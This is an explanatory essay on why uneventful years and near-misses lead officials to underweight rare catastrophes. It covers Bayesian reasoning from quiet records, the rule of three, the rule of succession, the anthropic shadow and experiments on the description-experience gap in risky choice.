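# Near-misses and uneventful experience as reasons officials discount rare catastrophes

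## Rare catastrophes, quiet records and near-misses

Governments have to guard against disasters that are unlikely in any one year but very damaging when they come, such as a tsunami, a pandemic or a flood that overtops a city's levees. The officials in charge usually hold the job for a few years. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an official who does nothing has a 96% chance (0.99⁴) of serving a four-year term without one. A precaution that halves the danger raises that chance to 98%. Most officials therefore leave office having seen no disaster, whether they neglected the danger or worked hard on it, and they cannot tell from that experience which policy was better.

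The public faces the danger for longer than any one official does. Ten such officials in a row serve for forty years, over which a 1% annual chance of disaster adds up to a 33% chance of at least one. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, made a similar calculation in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, written after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. If a tsunami of that size kills 250,000 people and comes once a century on average, he argued, it causes an average of 2,500 deaths a year, and a government that could cut the toll substantially at moderate cost should do so. On Posner's numbers, a four-year term carries 10,000 expected deaths, though the official will most probably see none.

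Researchers in psychology, management and political science have asked whether uneventful experience of this kind lowers concern about the danger, and by how much.

### Annual hazard, quiet record, near-miss

The annual hazard is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year. According to *100-Year Flood*, a guide from the US Geological Survey, a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and hydrologists dislike the term because people think it means such floods come on a schedule. A town's chance this year is 1% whether it flooded last year or has stayed dry for fifty years. Small annual chances also add up faster than most people expect. A house on a 100-year flood plain has at least a 26% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage, as a hydrologist explains in St. Croix 360's *What's a 100-year flood?* (2021).

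Even for rivers, the 1% is an estimate. Hydrologists need at least ten years of measurements to calculate it, trust thirty years more than ten, and revise the figure after new floods. Dams and new housing can also change the hazard. Many of the catastrophes that worry governments have no comparable measurements, so officials start from an expert's judgment and have little to check it against except what happens each year.

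A quiet record is a run of years in which a feared catastrophe has not happened. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Ido Erev give an everyday example in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*. Many Israeli drivers paid for a car radio with a detachable front panel, which protects it from thieves, but stopped using the feature within a year because nothing much had happened lately. A quiet record like this is hard to interpret, because some of those radios may have escaped theft only because their owners had been taking the panel with them.

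A near-miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, partly by chance. For example, a driver looks down at a phone, drifts across the centre line, and finds the other lane empty. This definition follows Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. Hospitals often use the word more loosely. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) defines a near-miss as an act or omission that could have harmed a patient but did not, through "chance, prevention, or mitigation". By that definition, a wrong dose caught by a pharmacist is a near-miss, even though the hospital's check worked as designed.

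A near-miss should offer some reassurance if a safeguard prevented the accident, but none if luck did. Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have tended to assume that only chance separates a near-accident from an accident, an assumption that the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) traces to 1931. In practice, safeguards and luck usually both contribute. When two aircraft nearly collide, a controller's late warning and a few seconds of luck may both have been necessary, and the people involved have some choice about which to credit.

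Most near-misses are undramatic. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen distinguish harrowing escapes, such as a firefighter leaving a building moments before it collapses, from the small failures that occur in daily business, cause no immediate harm and often pass without comment. In a later article, Tinsley, a management professor at Georgetown University, writes that near-misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. That is a reason to study them, but officials would also need to know how many near-misses are not followed by disaster to judge how alarmed to be.

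### Three effects of uneventful experience

People underweight a rare event when they choose as if it were less likely than it is. Hertwig and Erev report this across experiments in which people learned the odds by watching outcomes instead of reading them. One of their everyday examples is a doctor who takes blood without gloves, probably because past patients have done the doctor no harm. Yet when researchers asked people in the experiments to estimate how likely the rare event was, their estimates were about right or a little too high. So the doctor may be able to state the risk of infection quite accurately and still not wear gloves.

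When a hurricane turns away from the coast at the last minute, a resident may be reassured that no disaster occurred or alarmed that one almost did. Tinsley and colleagues found that people made riskier decisions after the first interpretation and took more precautions after the second. The reassurance comes from how a person judges a single near-miss, but people can also underweight rare catastrophes when nothing has happened.

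Normalization of deviance is an organization's gradual acceptance of a known departure from safe practice because it has not yet caused a disaster. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA had kept flying shuttles with known damage to their booster seals. It also happens in more ordinary workplaces, such as hospitals. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, traces many serious medical errors to violations of recognized standards and describes how even flagrant violations can come to seem normal and persist for years. A new nurse can pick up the relaxed standard in her first week, before she has any uneventful experience of her own to reassure her.

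These are separate findings, supported by different kinds of evidence. An organization's rules may slip while everyone in it remains uneasy, and a person who ignores rare events when choosing between gambles may still be badly shaken by a near-miss. But the effects can reinforce one another. For example, an agency might inspect the gates of a dam every year until, after a dozen quiet years, a manager who is short of money lets the interval slip to two years. One spring a gate jams and the river crests just below the top of the dam. The manager concludes that the dam has more margin than the engineers thought, and the two-year interval goes into the manual. Faults now go unseen for longer and near-misses become more common, but almost all of them end harmlessly, and each one that does lengthens the quiet record. If the annual hazard has meanwhile tripled, from 1% to 3%, a four-year term still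 passes without a disaster 89% of the time, so the danger can grow a good deal before anyone notices it from experience.

*The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* (Bhardwaj and Akkermans, 2024) presents a computer simulation of a version of this loop, drawing on theories and accounts of past disasters. In the model, the absence of disasters leads regulators and the companies they oversee into a "confidence trap", in which they cooperate too closely and oversight stays thin until a disaster occurs. The paper attributes the excess cooperation to everyday work pressures, which can produce it without corruption, and rejects the usual explanation that industry has captured its regulator. A simulation built from accounts of disasters can show that the loop is possible and that a timely whistleblower might interrupt it, but it doesn't estimate how many agencies with long quiet records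 are in the trap and how many are simply safe.

### Low belief and weak incentives

An official may neglect a danger because he fails to appreciate the risk and thinks it improbable. He may also neglect a danger he thinks quite probable because he has little incentive to act when he would lose something by it and gain nothing.

A small model shows how easily the two pass for each other. Let *q* be the probability that the official gives to the disaster happening during the term, *r* the fraction of that probability which a precaution would remove, *K* the damage a disaster would do to the official's career, and *C* the political cost of the precaution. An official who thinks only of that career acts when

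*q* × *r* × *K* > *C*.

Suppose *q* is 4%, the precaution halves it, and the official would lose 100 units (*K*) from a disaster and 1 from taking the precaution. The left side is 2, so the official acts. If a long quiet record lowers *q* to 0.4%, the left side falls to 0.2 and the official does nothing. The left side is also 0.2 if *q* stays at 4% but *K* falls to 10 because voters would blame someone else, so the budget looks the same in both cases. Underweighting can have the same effect, since an official may say 4% but choose as if it were 0.4%. Sometimes inaction is right for the public too. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, observes that moving people away from coasts would save more lives than sirens but would probably cost more than it was worth, except in the most exposed places or on land of little value.

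Posner's explanation for the neglect of tsunamis starts with incentives. In the Project Syndicate article, he writes that a once-a-century disaster is as likely at the start of the century as at any other time, yet much less likely in the first decade than later. *'Splain Me This*, a Knowledge Problem blog post from the time, expresses bafflement at this sentence, but the arithmetic is sound, because the disaster has a one-in-ten chance of falling in the first decade, as in any other, and a nine-in-ten chance of falling in the remaining nine. A politician who will be gone by those later decades has a "truncated" risk of career damage from doing nothing. Posner adds that officials have too much to attend to and ignore whatever falls below a high threshold, and, separately, that people everywhere tend to write off low probabilities, which weakens political support for precautions. This last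 point connects beliefs with incentives, since a quiet record can make voters think a disaster is less likely, and their indifference then gives an official less reason to act, even if the official's own estimate of the risk has not changed.

Before the flood of 2005, the US Army Corps of Engineers had put the annual risk of such a flood in New Orleans at 0.33%, which Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, considers high for a disaster of that size. The government had this estimate, so ignorance cannot be the explanation, though we can't tell from the estimate how any particular official felt about the risk. The French minister Roselyne Bachelot acted on her concern when swine flu spread during her time in office, buying millions of doses of vaccine and 1.7 billion masks. Most of the stock went unused. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Newsday used her story to illustrate how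 seldom politicians have an incentive to prepare. Any minister who watched the episode could learn to hold back next time without thinking pandemics any less likely.

In a theoretical model by Galanis (2026), a disaster always raises the hazard that people perceive, but the effort put into preventing further harm can still fall. This is because the disaster has destroyed output, and rebuilding competes for money, staff and political attention. A drop in prevention spending after a catastrophe would then not be evidence of complacency.

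The reasons governments give don't settle the matter either. They often say they lack money, according to PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2011* (2011), a United Nations assessment, but how they divide the money they have reflects political priorities. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a study of why societies mismanage rare catastrophic risks, lists causes of both kinds: events that nobody remembers don't come to mind, large death tolls numb people, and the prospect of punishment deters too little. Budgets, laws and staffing levels, which make up much of the evidence on governments, reflect all these causes together. To separate them, a researcher would have to ask officials privately for their probability estimates, or compare officials who hold the same beliefs but have different amounts of time left in office. The distinction matters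 for policy because better information won't change what officials do if they already believe the estimated probability.

### Officials, students and volunteers

The officials considered here are ministers, legislators, agency managers and military staff, whose exposure to rare dangers differs. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who spends twenty years in one agency has an 18% chance of experiencing it in that time, compared with 4% for a minister who serves a single term. Military staff may change posts every few years, so most of their record of uneventful years comes from their predecessors.

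Few officials have taken part in the relevant experiments, most of which used students or online volunteers. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, came closer than most to testing officials by recruiting NASA employees and contractors as well as students, and the two groups judged near-misses in much the same way. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested politicians directly, but on other kinds of decision. They gave tasks to incumbents in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone to common errors as other people. The politicians were more willing to persist with a failing course after sinking money into it, and more likely to stick to whatever policy the task presented as the status quo. Both tendencies would help keep a relaxed safety standard in place, although the tasks did not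 test how politicians learn from years without a disaster.

The broadest comparison of political elites and ordinary people is weaker evidence that they respond alike than it first appears. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, collected experiments run on both groups and found that their responses differed in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the broad pattern but noted that it might mislead, because two groups will look alike if a treatment affects neither. Of the 139 comparisons they thought relevant, the treatment affected the public in only 28 and the elites in only 30. Elites and the public differed in 43% of the 28 comparisons where the treatment affected the public, though Guntermann and Lenz consider that number of comparisons too small for strong conclusions.

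Results from volunteers are therefore a fair first guess about officials, but the size of any effect is quite uncertain. Their situations also differ. Volunteers in the experiments on rare events often had only the outcomes on the screen to go on, whereas an official usually has a written estimate of the risk alongside the quiet record, and staff whose job is to point to that estimate.

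## What quiet years and near-misses should teach about risk

Ten years without a disaster are evidence that the annual hazard is low, so an official should end the decade a little less worried than at its start. It is a mistake, however, to relax more than the record justifies. How much it justifies depends mainly on what the official had good reason to believe beforehand and on whether the danger has stayed the same.

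### The rule of three

In the 1990s, some surgeons were reporting new keyhole operations with no deaths. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication nobody has seen can still happen. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a complication that has not occurred in *n* patients could have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*.

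The rule follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the annual hazard, and assume that it is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the hazard, the luckier such a run would be, so we can look for the hazard at which it would take one-in-twenty luck:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Ten years is too short for this approximation, which Eypasch and colleagues recommend only for more than 30 trials. The exact figure for ten years is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26% a year.

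Ten years without a flood are not enough to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that a river floods one year in four on average. It would take about 300 flood-free years to rule out a yearly chance above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, NASA managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. To support that figure from a record of safe flights alone, they would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

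The 26% is an upper limit, and an official who used it as an estimate would badly overstate the risk. Suppose a ministry monitors ten unrelated hazards, each quiet for ten years. If it uses 26% for each, it will calculate a 95% chance of at least one disaster next year, even though the hazards have gone a combined hundred years without one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same criticism in general terms, that combining several such figures compounds their pessimism.

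The higher figure is not always the cautious one either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, report that Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three allows a false-positive rate of up to 3 in 13,000, which would give her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%, so the "conservative" higher rate would have made the danger to her look almost three times smaller.

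### The rule of succession

An estimate, unlike a limit, needs a starting belief. The classic recipe is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous. It starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *m* quiet years, each value keeps a weight in proportion to (1 − *p*)ᵐ, its probability of producing that record, so the high values fade. The average of what remains is the chance of a disaster in the following year:

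1/(*m* + 2).

If there have been *r* disasters in *m* years, the formula becomes (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2). Ten quiet years give 1/12, or 8.3%, and a hundred give about 1%. Like the rule of three, this assumes that the years are independent and the hazard doesn't change.

The weak point is the starting belief that all values of *p* are equally likely. It implies a one-half chance of disaster in the first year, which hardly anyone believes about a dam or a pandemic. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, shows that the rule's early advocates understood this. Laplace calculated from 5,000 years of history, or 1,826,213 days, that the odds are 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. Critics have ridiculed the calculation ever since, but Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons. Richard Price, who published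 Thomas Bayes's work on the problem in 1764, warned that such deductions "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature".

Total ignorance is also hard to express as a probability. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because they started from different beliefs without noticing. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, and the second gave it 1/11.

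Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that gives the same answer in any unit of time. After *T* quiet years, the chance that the next *t* years will also be quiet is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). For the region with the quiet decade, this puts the chance of an earthquake at 9% for the next year and 50% for the next ten. They warn that the formula is a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. This is usually the case for the catastrophes that governments plan for. If hydrologists have sound reasons for estimating a 1% annual flood risk, an official who ignores them and applies the formula to ten years without a flood will overestimate the next year's risk about ninefold.

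Winkler and colleagues found a similar problem with several starting beliefs that statisticians regard as neutral. After ten trials without an event, these gave 95% limits ranging from almost zero to 23.8%. They advise using whatever one knows. In their main example, radiologists have an old contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one that has caused none in its first 167 patients. Under the rule of three, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. When they start instead from a belief centred on the old agent's rate, they estimate the new agent's rate at 0.022%.

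The estimate falls steeply after only 167 patients because they gave the starting belief little weight, equivalent to having already seen 28 patients. Had they given it the weight of 5,000, the estimate would have stayed close to 0.145%. Likewise, an official's concern should fall quickly if the original estimate was little more than a guess, and slowly if it rested on a lot of evidence.

### Weighing one estimate against another

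Officials often have to choose between experts who disagree. Suppose that one group of engineers puts the annual hazard of a dam failing at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the official has no reason to prefer either. By Bayes's theorem, the odds after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is on one view than on the other. For ten quiet years, the odds on the 1% estimate become

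1 × (0.99¹⁰ / 0.999¹⁰) = 0.904 / 0.990 = 0.913.

Odds of 0.913 to 1 equal a probability of 48%, so ten years without a failure lower the official's belief in the higher estimate from 50% to 48%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by belief, falls from 0.55% a year to 0.53%. The change is small because a quiet decade was likely whichever group was right.

If the high estimate is 20% instead of 1%, the chance of ten quiet years is only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and belief in that estimate falls from 50% to 10%. The weighted average falls from 10% a year to 2%, so the official has good reason to relax. The table shows how belief in various high estimates should decline when the alternative is 0.1% and the two start out equally credible.

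| Higher estimate of the annual hazard | At the start | After 10 quiet years | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 48% | 39% | 29% |
| 5% | 50% | 38% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Ten quiet years are strong evidence against a forecast of disaster within a few years, but very weak evidence against a forecast of one within a century, and officials can easily confuse the two. An official who initially gives equal credence to annual probabilities of 20%, 1% and 0.1% should lower the weighted average from 7% to 1.6% after ten quiet years, but nearly all of that fall comes from the 20% estimate becoming less credible. The relative odds of 1% and 0.1% hardly change, so the failure of the most alarming forecast is no reason to dismiss the moderate one.

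Nobody can say that an official is wrong to worry less about a hazard without knowing how likely the official first thought it was. An official who once put the risk at 20% and now puts it at 2% may have reasoned well. But if engineers had solid grounds for an estimate of 1%, an official who acts as if it were 0.1% after a quiet decade has reasoned badly.

### When the hazard grows

If a hazard doesn't change, five quiet years followed by a disaster are as probable as a disaster followed by five quiet years. Mathematicians call a sequence exchangeable when the order of its outcomes doesn't affect its probability, and Zabell uses the idea to explain why different derivations of the rule of succession agree. Exchangeability fails for an ageing dam or a flood plain where people keep building.

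If the annual chance of a disaster starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, it reaches 1.6% in the fifth year, and the chance of a disaster at some point in those five years is 3.1%. In the sixth year alone, the chance is 3.2%. An official will very probably reach the sixth year without a disaster, and then face more risk in that year than in the previous five combined. The same is true of the next two years, because each number in a doubling series is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones.

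A clean record does little to show whether a hazard is growing. Suppose an official starts out thinking it equally likely that the annual risk stays at 0.1% or that it starts there and doubles every year. After five quiet years, the official should still give doubling a 49% chance, even though the risk in the sixth year would be 3.2% with doubling and 0.1% without it. Ten quiet years would lower the chance of doubling to 22%, but if the hazard really was doubling, the risk of disaster in the tenth year was 51%. To detect the growth in time, the official has to look at its causes, such as the condition of the concrete or the number of houses below the dam.

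### What near-misses add

Disasters may be too rare to count, but the events that could lead to them often are not. If near-misses come at a steady rate, then

annual hazard ≈ near-misses per year × chance that each one becomes a disaster.

If a near-miss happens once every five years, and each has a 10% chance of becoming a disaster, the risk of disaster is 0.2 × 0.1, or about 2% a year. Over a decade, the risk is 18%.

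A quiet record can be evidence of higher or lower risk, depending on how many near-misses it includes. Suppose the engineers who put the dam's annual hazard at 1% and 0.1% agree that one emergency in ten would end in failure. The first group must then expect an emergency every ten years, and the second every hundred. Two emergencies in the quiet decade would be about 41 times as probable if the first group is right, so they should raise the official's belief in the 1% estimate from 50% to 98%. If there were no emergencies, that belief should fall to about 29%. An official who knows only that the dam went ten years without failing, which is true in both cases, should stay at the 48% calculated earlier.

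Engineers have worked on this approach for decades, because most industries have had too few major accidents for conventional statistics. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) uses simulations to compare several ways of estimating accident rates from near-misses, and *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis* (Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, 2014) proposes a Bayesian method for the same purpose. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standing programme for screening events for accident precursors. The hardest number to obtain is the chance that a near-miss becomes a disaster. If it is 1% rather than 10%, the hazard in the first example falls from 2% a year to 0.2%, and a handful of near-misses that all ended well is too little evidence to show which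 figure is right.

Some near-misses should lower an official's estimate of risk. A town behind a floodgate might face high water about once every five years. The gate is either good and fails 1% of the time, or poor and fails half the time, and the official thinks the two are equally likely. The average failure rate is then 25.5%, which makes the flood hazard about 5% a year. If high water comes and the gate holds, the official's belief that the gate is good should rise to 66%, because a good gate is almost twice as likely to hold as a poor one. The hazard estimate should fall to 3.5%. After five successes in a row, it should be about 0.5%.

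If the gate jams and the town stays dry only because the rain stops early, the official should raise the hazard estimate sharply, to nearly 10% a year. A poor gate is fifty times more likely to jam than a good one, and the town cannot count on the rain stopping early next time. A resident who looks only at the dry streets would see no difference between the two events.

The estimated hazard can rise even when the gate holds. If the official also learns from the same high water that the river now rises every year instead of every fifth year, the hazard after one success is about 17%, more than three times the original estimate. The more frequent high water raises the estimate by more than the gate's success lowers it.

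Survival can be informative in this way on a much larger scale. In a model from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), the more global disasters a planet's inhabitants find in their past, the less credible it is that such disasters usually kill everyone.

### Catastrophes that would leave no observers

Nobody could ever find human extinction in the historical record the way they can find a flood that survivors wrote down. Ćirković and colleagues call this unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow, and argue that it leads people to underestimate the most destructive risks.

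Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have reduced the human population to about a thousand some 74,000 years ago. Let *P* be the chance of such an eruption in a given period and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Among all the histories that end with someone alive, the share that includes an eruption is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

With *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. Among a thousand planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. The other 500 would have no eruption. That leaves 550 planets with people to study the rocks, and only 50 of them, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9% for the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no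 confidence" in estimates based on history for events certain to wipe out humanity.

They apply the argument to supereruptions, asteroid impacts and other hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors and that scientists estimate largely from traces on Earth. They also use it against a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The problem largely doesn't affect evidence from beyond the Earth, such as astronomers' knowledge of the stars near the Sun. It also doesn't affect estimates of ordinary floods and pandemics, because these leave plenty of survivors.

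The main objection is that long survival is itself evidence of a low hazard. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had other evidence. Suppose Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog sometimes barks at heads, but this time it stays silent throughout. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, once geologists have counted the eruptions, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that none was fatal.

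Jacob would still have existed if the dog had barked, so Thomas adds a second case. Jack lives on Earth and Jill on Mars, so only Jill could have survived to observe a fatal eruption on Earth. But both know the Earth's full geological history, and if Jill may treat the Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare, it is hard to see why Jack may not. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point with a catastrophe that kills nobody but sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green.

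The factor of 5.5 comes from working out what survivors should expect to find if *P* is 0.5, which is eruptions in about one period in eleven. It does not follow that survivors who find that rate should conclude that *P* is 0.5. Among survivors, a record of eleven periods with exactly one eruption is about four times as probable if *P* is 0.5 as it is if *P* is 1/11. But surviving eleven periods at all is about 280 times as probable at the lower rate. When both are counted, the evidence favours 1/11 by roughly 72 to 1. Thomas compares the error to base-rate neglect, in which someone interprets a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

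The objection seems right that the thousand planets make the shadow look persuasive only because the example fixes *P* at 0.5 from the start, when the survivors do not know *P*. Still, the argument depends on a contested premise about how people should reason from facts about who and where they are, and Thomas expects disagreement over it. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* reaches the same conclusion from a rival premise, that people should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers. In its example, humanity had a 1% chance of surviving the Cold War if the underlying nuclear risk was high and a 90% chance if it was low. If high and low risk were equally likely at the start, survival lowers the probability that the risk was high from 50% to 1.1%.

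The dispute matters very little for an official with a short record. Suppose that a hazard would kill everyone, and that annual risks of 1% and 0.1% are equally credible at the start. Ten years of survival lowers belief in the 1% figure from 50% to 48% if survival counts as ordinary evidence, and leaves it at 50% if survival counts for nothing. The dispute matters more over very long periods, such as the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed. Thomas defends a calculation by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues in which that survival favours a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. The calculation covers only natural risks, so it doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, which people have had for only about eighty years.

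## Why rare events learned from experience weigh too little in choices

Few officials calculate what years without a disaster imply about the risk. They watch how each year turns out and choose accordingly. Doctors do much the same when they advise parents about a vaccine. A parent who looks up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough will read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The doctor can read the same figure, but a doctor who has vaccinated a thousand children has a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure follow. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, suggest that parents and doctors may disagree about vaccination because a rare side effect may matter less to someone who has given many vaccinations and never seen it.

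When people read the odds of a gamble, they tend to choose as if its rare outcomes were more likely than they are. This is a central claim of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. When people learn the odds by watching outcomes, they tend to give rare ones too little weight instead. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap.

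### Three ways to learn from outcomes

In the standard experiment, a participant sees two unlabelled buttons on a screen. One might always pay $3, while the other has an 80% chance of paying $4 and otherwise pays nothing. She has to find this out by clicking.

With free sampling, each click shows the participant one randomly drawn outcome, without her winning or losing any money. She can click as often as she likes, in any order, before making a single choice for real money.

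With partial feedback, the participant might make a hundred choices or more. She is paid for each one, but sees only the payoff from the button she clicked. Trying the other button may cost her money, so she has to balance learning about it against earning more now.

With full feedback, every click counts too, but the screen also shows what the other button would have paid, so she can learn about both buttons without giving anything up.

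An official's time in office resembles the feedback experiments more than free sampling, because each year's policy has consequences. A minister who puts off raising a levee gets nearly full feedback, since the height of the river shows each year whether the extra metre would have mattered. Banning a drug gives only partial feedback, because nobody sees what the drug would have done.

### The insurance problem

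Hertwig and colleagues tested free sampling with 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. Half read the odds, and half clicked buttons to sample outcomes. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 people in each group answered each one.

One of the six resembles a decision about insurance. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, like a premium, or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

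The table shows how many students chose the riskier option in all six problems.

| Riskier option | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose the riskier option after reading the odds | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
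| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

Sampling led people to take more risks when the rare outcome was bad and fewer when it was good, as one would expect if rare outcomes of both kinds had too little influence. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Each percentage is based on 25 people, so the individual figures are rough, but five of the six differences were statistically significant.

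The result held up in a different population. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, gave the same six problems to psychology students in Basel, who sampled the outcomes, and to a comparison group, who read the odds online. In the insurance problem, 37% of those who read the odds took the certain loss, compared with 11% of those who sampled. Both groups gambled more than the Technion students had. Across all six problems, the difference between the two groups averaged 27 percentage points.

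### What small samples leave out

The students who sampled at the Technion took a median of only 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button. If each draw has a 10% chance of a loss, someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing one. In Basel the median was 11 draws, and in half of all trials the rare outcome never appeared.

Larger samples mislead people too, though less often. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a button with a 10% risk of a loss. They see the loss twice on average, but 392 people see it once or never, 285 see it exactly twice, and 323 see it more often. Those 392 will probably think the loss is rarer than it is. The average is still two because some of the 323 see the loss four or five times, but more people underestimate the risk than overestimate it. In the actual experiment, 78% of the students who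 sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

The outcomes that samplers saw shaped their choices. In the insurance problem, 12 of the 25 samplers saw the large loss less often than expected, and all 12 gambled. Of the other 13, seven (54%) took the certain loss, not far below the 64% among students who had read the odds.

Stopping early is partly a reasonable way to save time, but small samples also make a choice look easier than it is. Someone who has drawn seven zeros from the gamble is comparing a loss of 3 with no loss, and has no obvious reason to keep clicking. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) measured this effect by reanalysing more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average payoffs of the two options typically differed by 19% for people who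 read the odds, while the payoffs seen by people who sampled differed by about 40%.

People then picked the option that had done better in their own sample 89% of the time when the sample was missing an outcome, and 66% of the time when it included every outcome. People who read the odds picked the option with the higher average payoff only 55% of the time. The samplers were therefore using their evidence fairly well, and the problem was the outcomes missing from it. An official who picks the policy that has done best over four years will usually pick the one without the precaution, because it has cost less and nothing has gone wrong.

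Shteingart and Loewenstein (2015), in *The Effect of Sample Size and Cognitive Strategy on Probability Estimation Bias*, doubt that small samples can explain why people underweight rare events so consistently. Whether a sample makes a rare event look too rare depends on how people turn it into an estimate, and on tiny differences in its size. If an event has a 10% chance on each draw, only 35% of people see it less often than expected in ten draws. With eleven draws, 70% do, because one sighting in eleven is slightly below 10%. It is hard to believe that one extra draw changes behaviour that much. Shteingart and Loewenstein propose a different learning process, which produces underweighting more consistently. Their objection counts against the simplest version of the sampling account, in which people compare what they have seen with the true odds. It is weaker when the event has never appeared,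 since such a sample gives nobody a reason to think the event common.

### How large the gap is

Wulff and colleagues pooled studies that all used free sampling. People who sampled differed from people who read the odds by 9.7 percentage points on a simple count of choices in the expected direction, and by 13.4 points on a second measure that compares choices with the predictions of prospect theory. Results varied a good deal between studies, and 12 of 33 data sets showed no gap in the expected direction on the simple count.

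The type of problem affected the gap most. The gap averaged 20.2 points when one option was safe and the other risky, compared with about 7.5 when both were risky, where it almost vanished on the simple count. Rarer outcomes produced larger gaps only in problems with a safe option. Most of the early experiments offered a safe option, which helps explain why their results look so striking.

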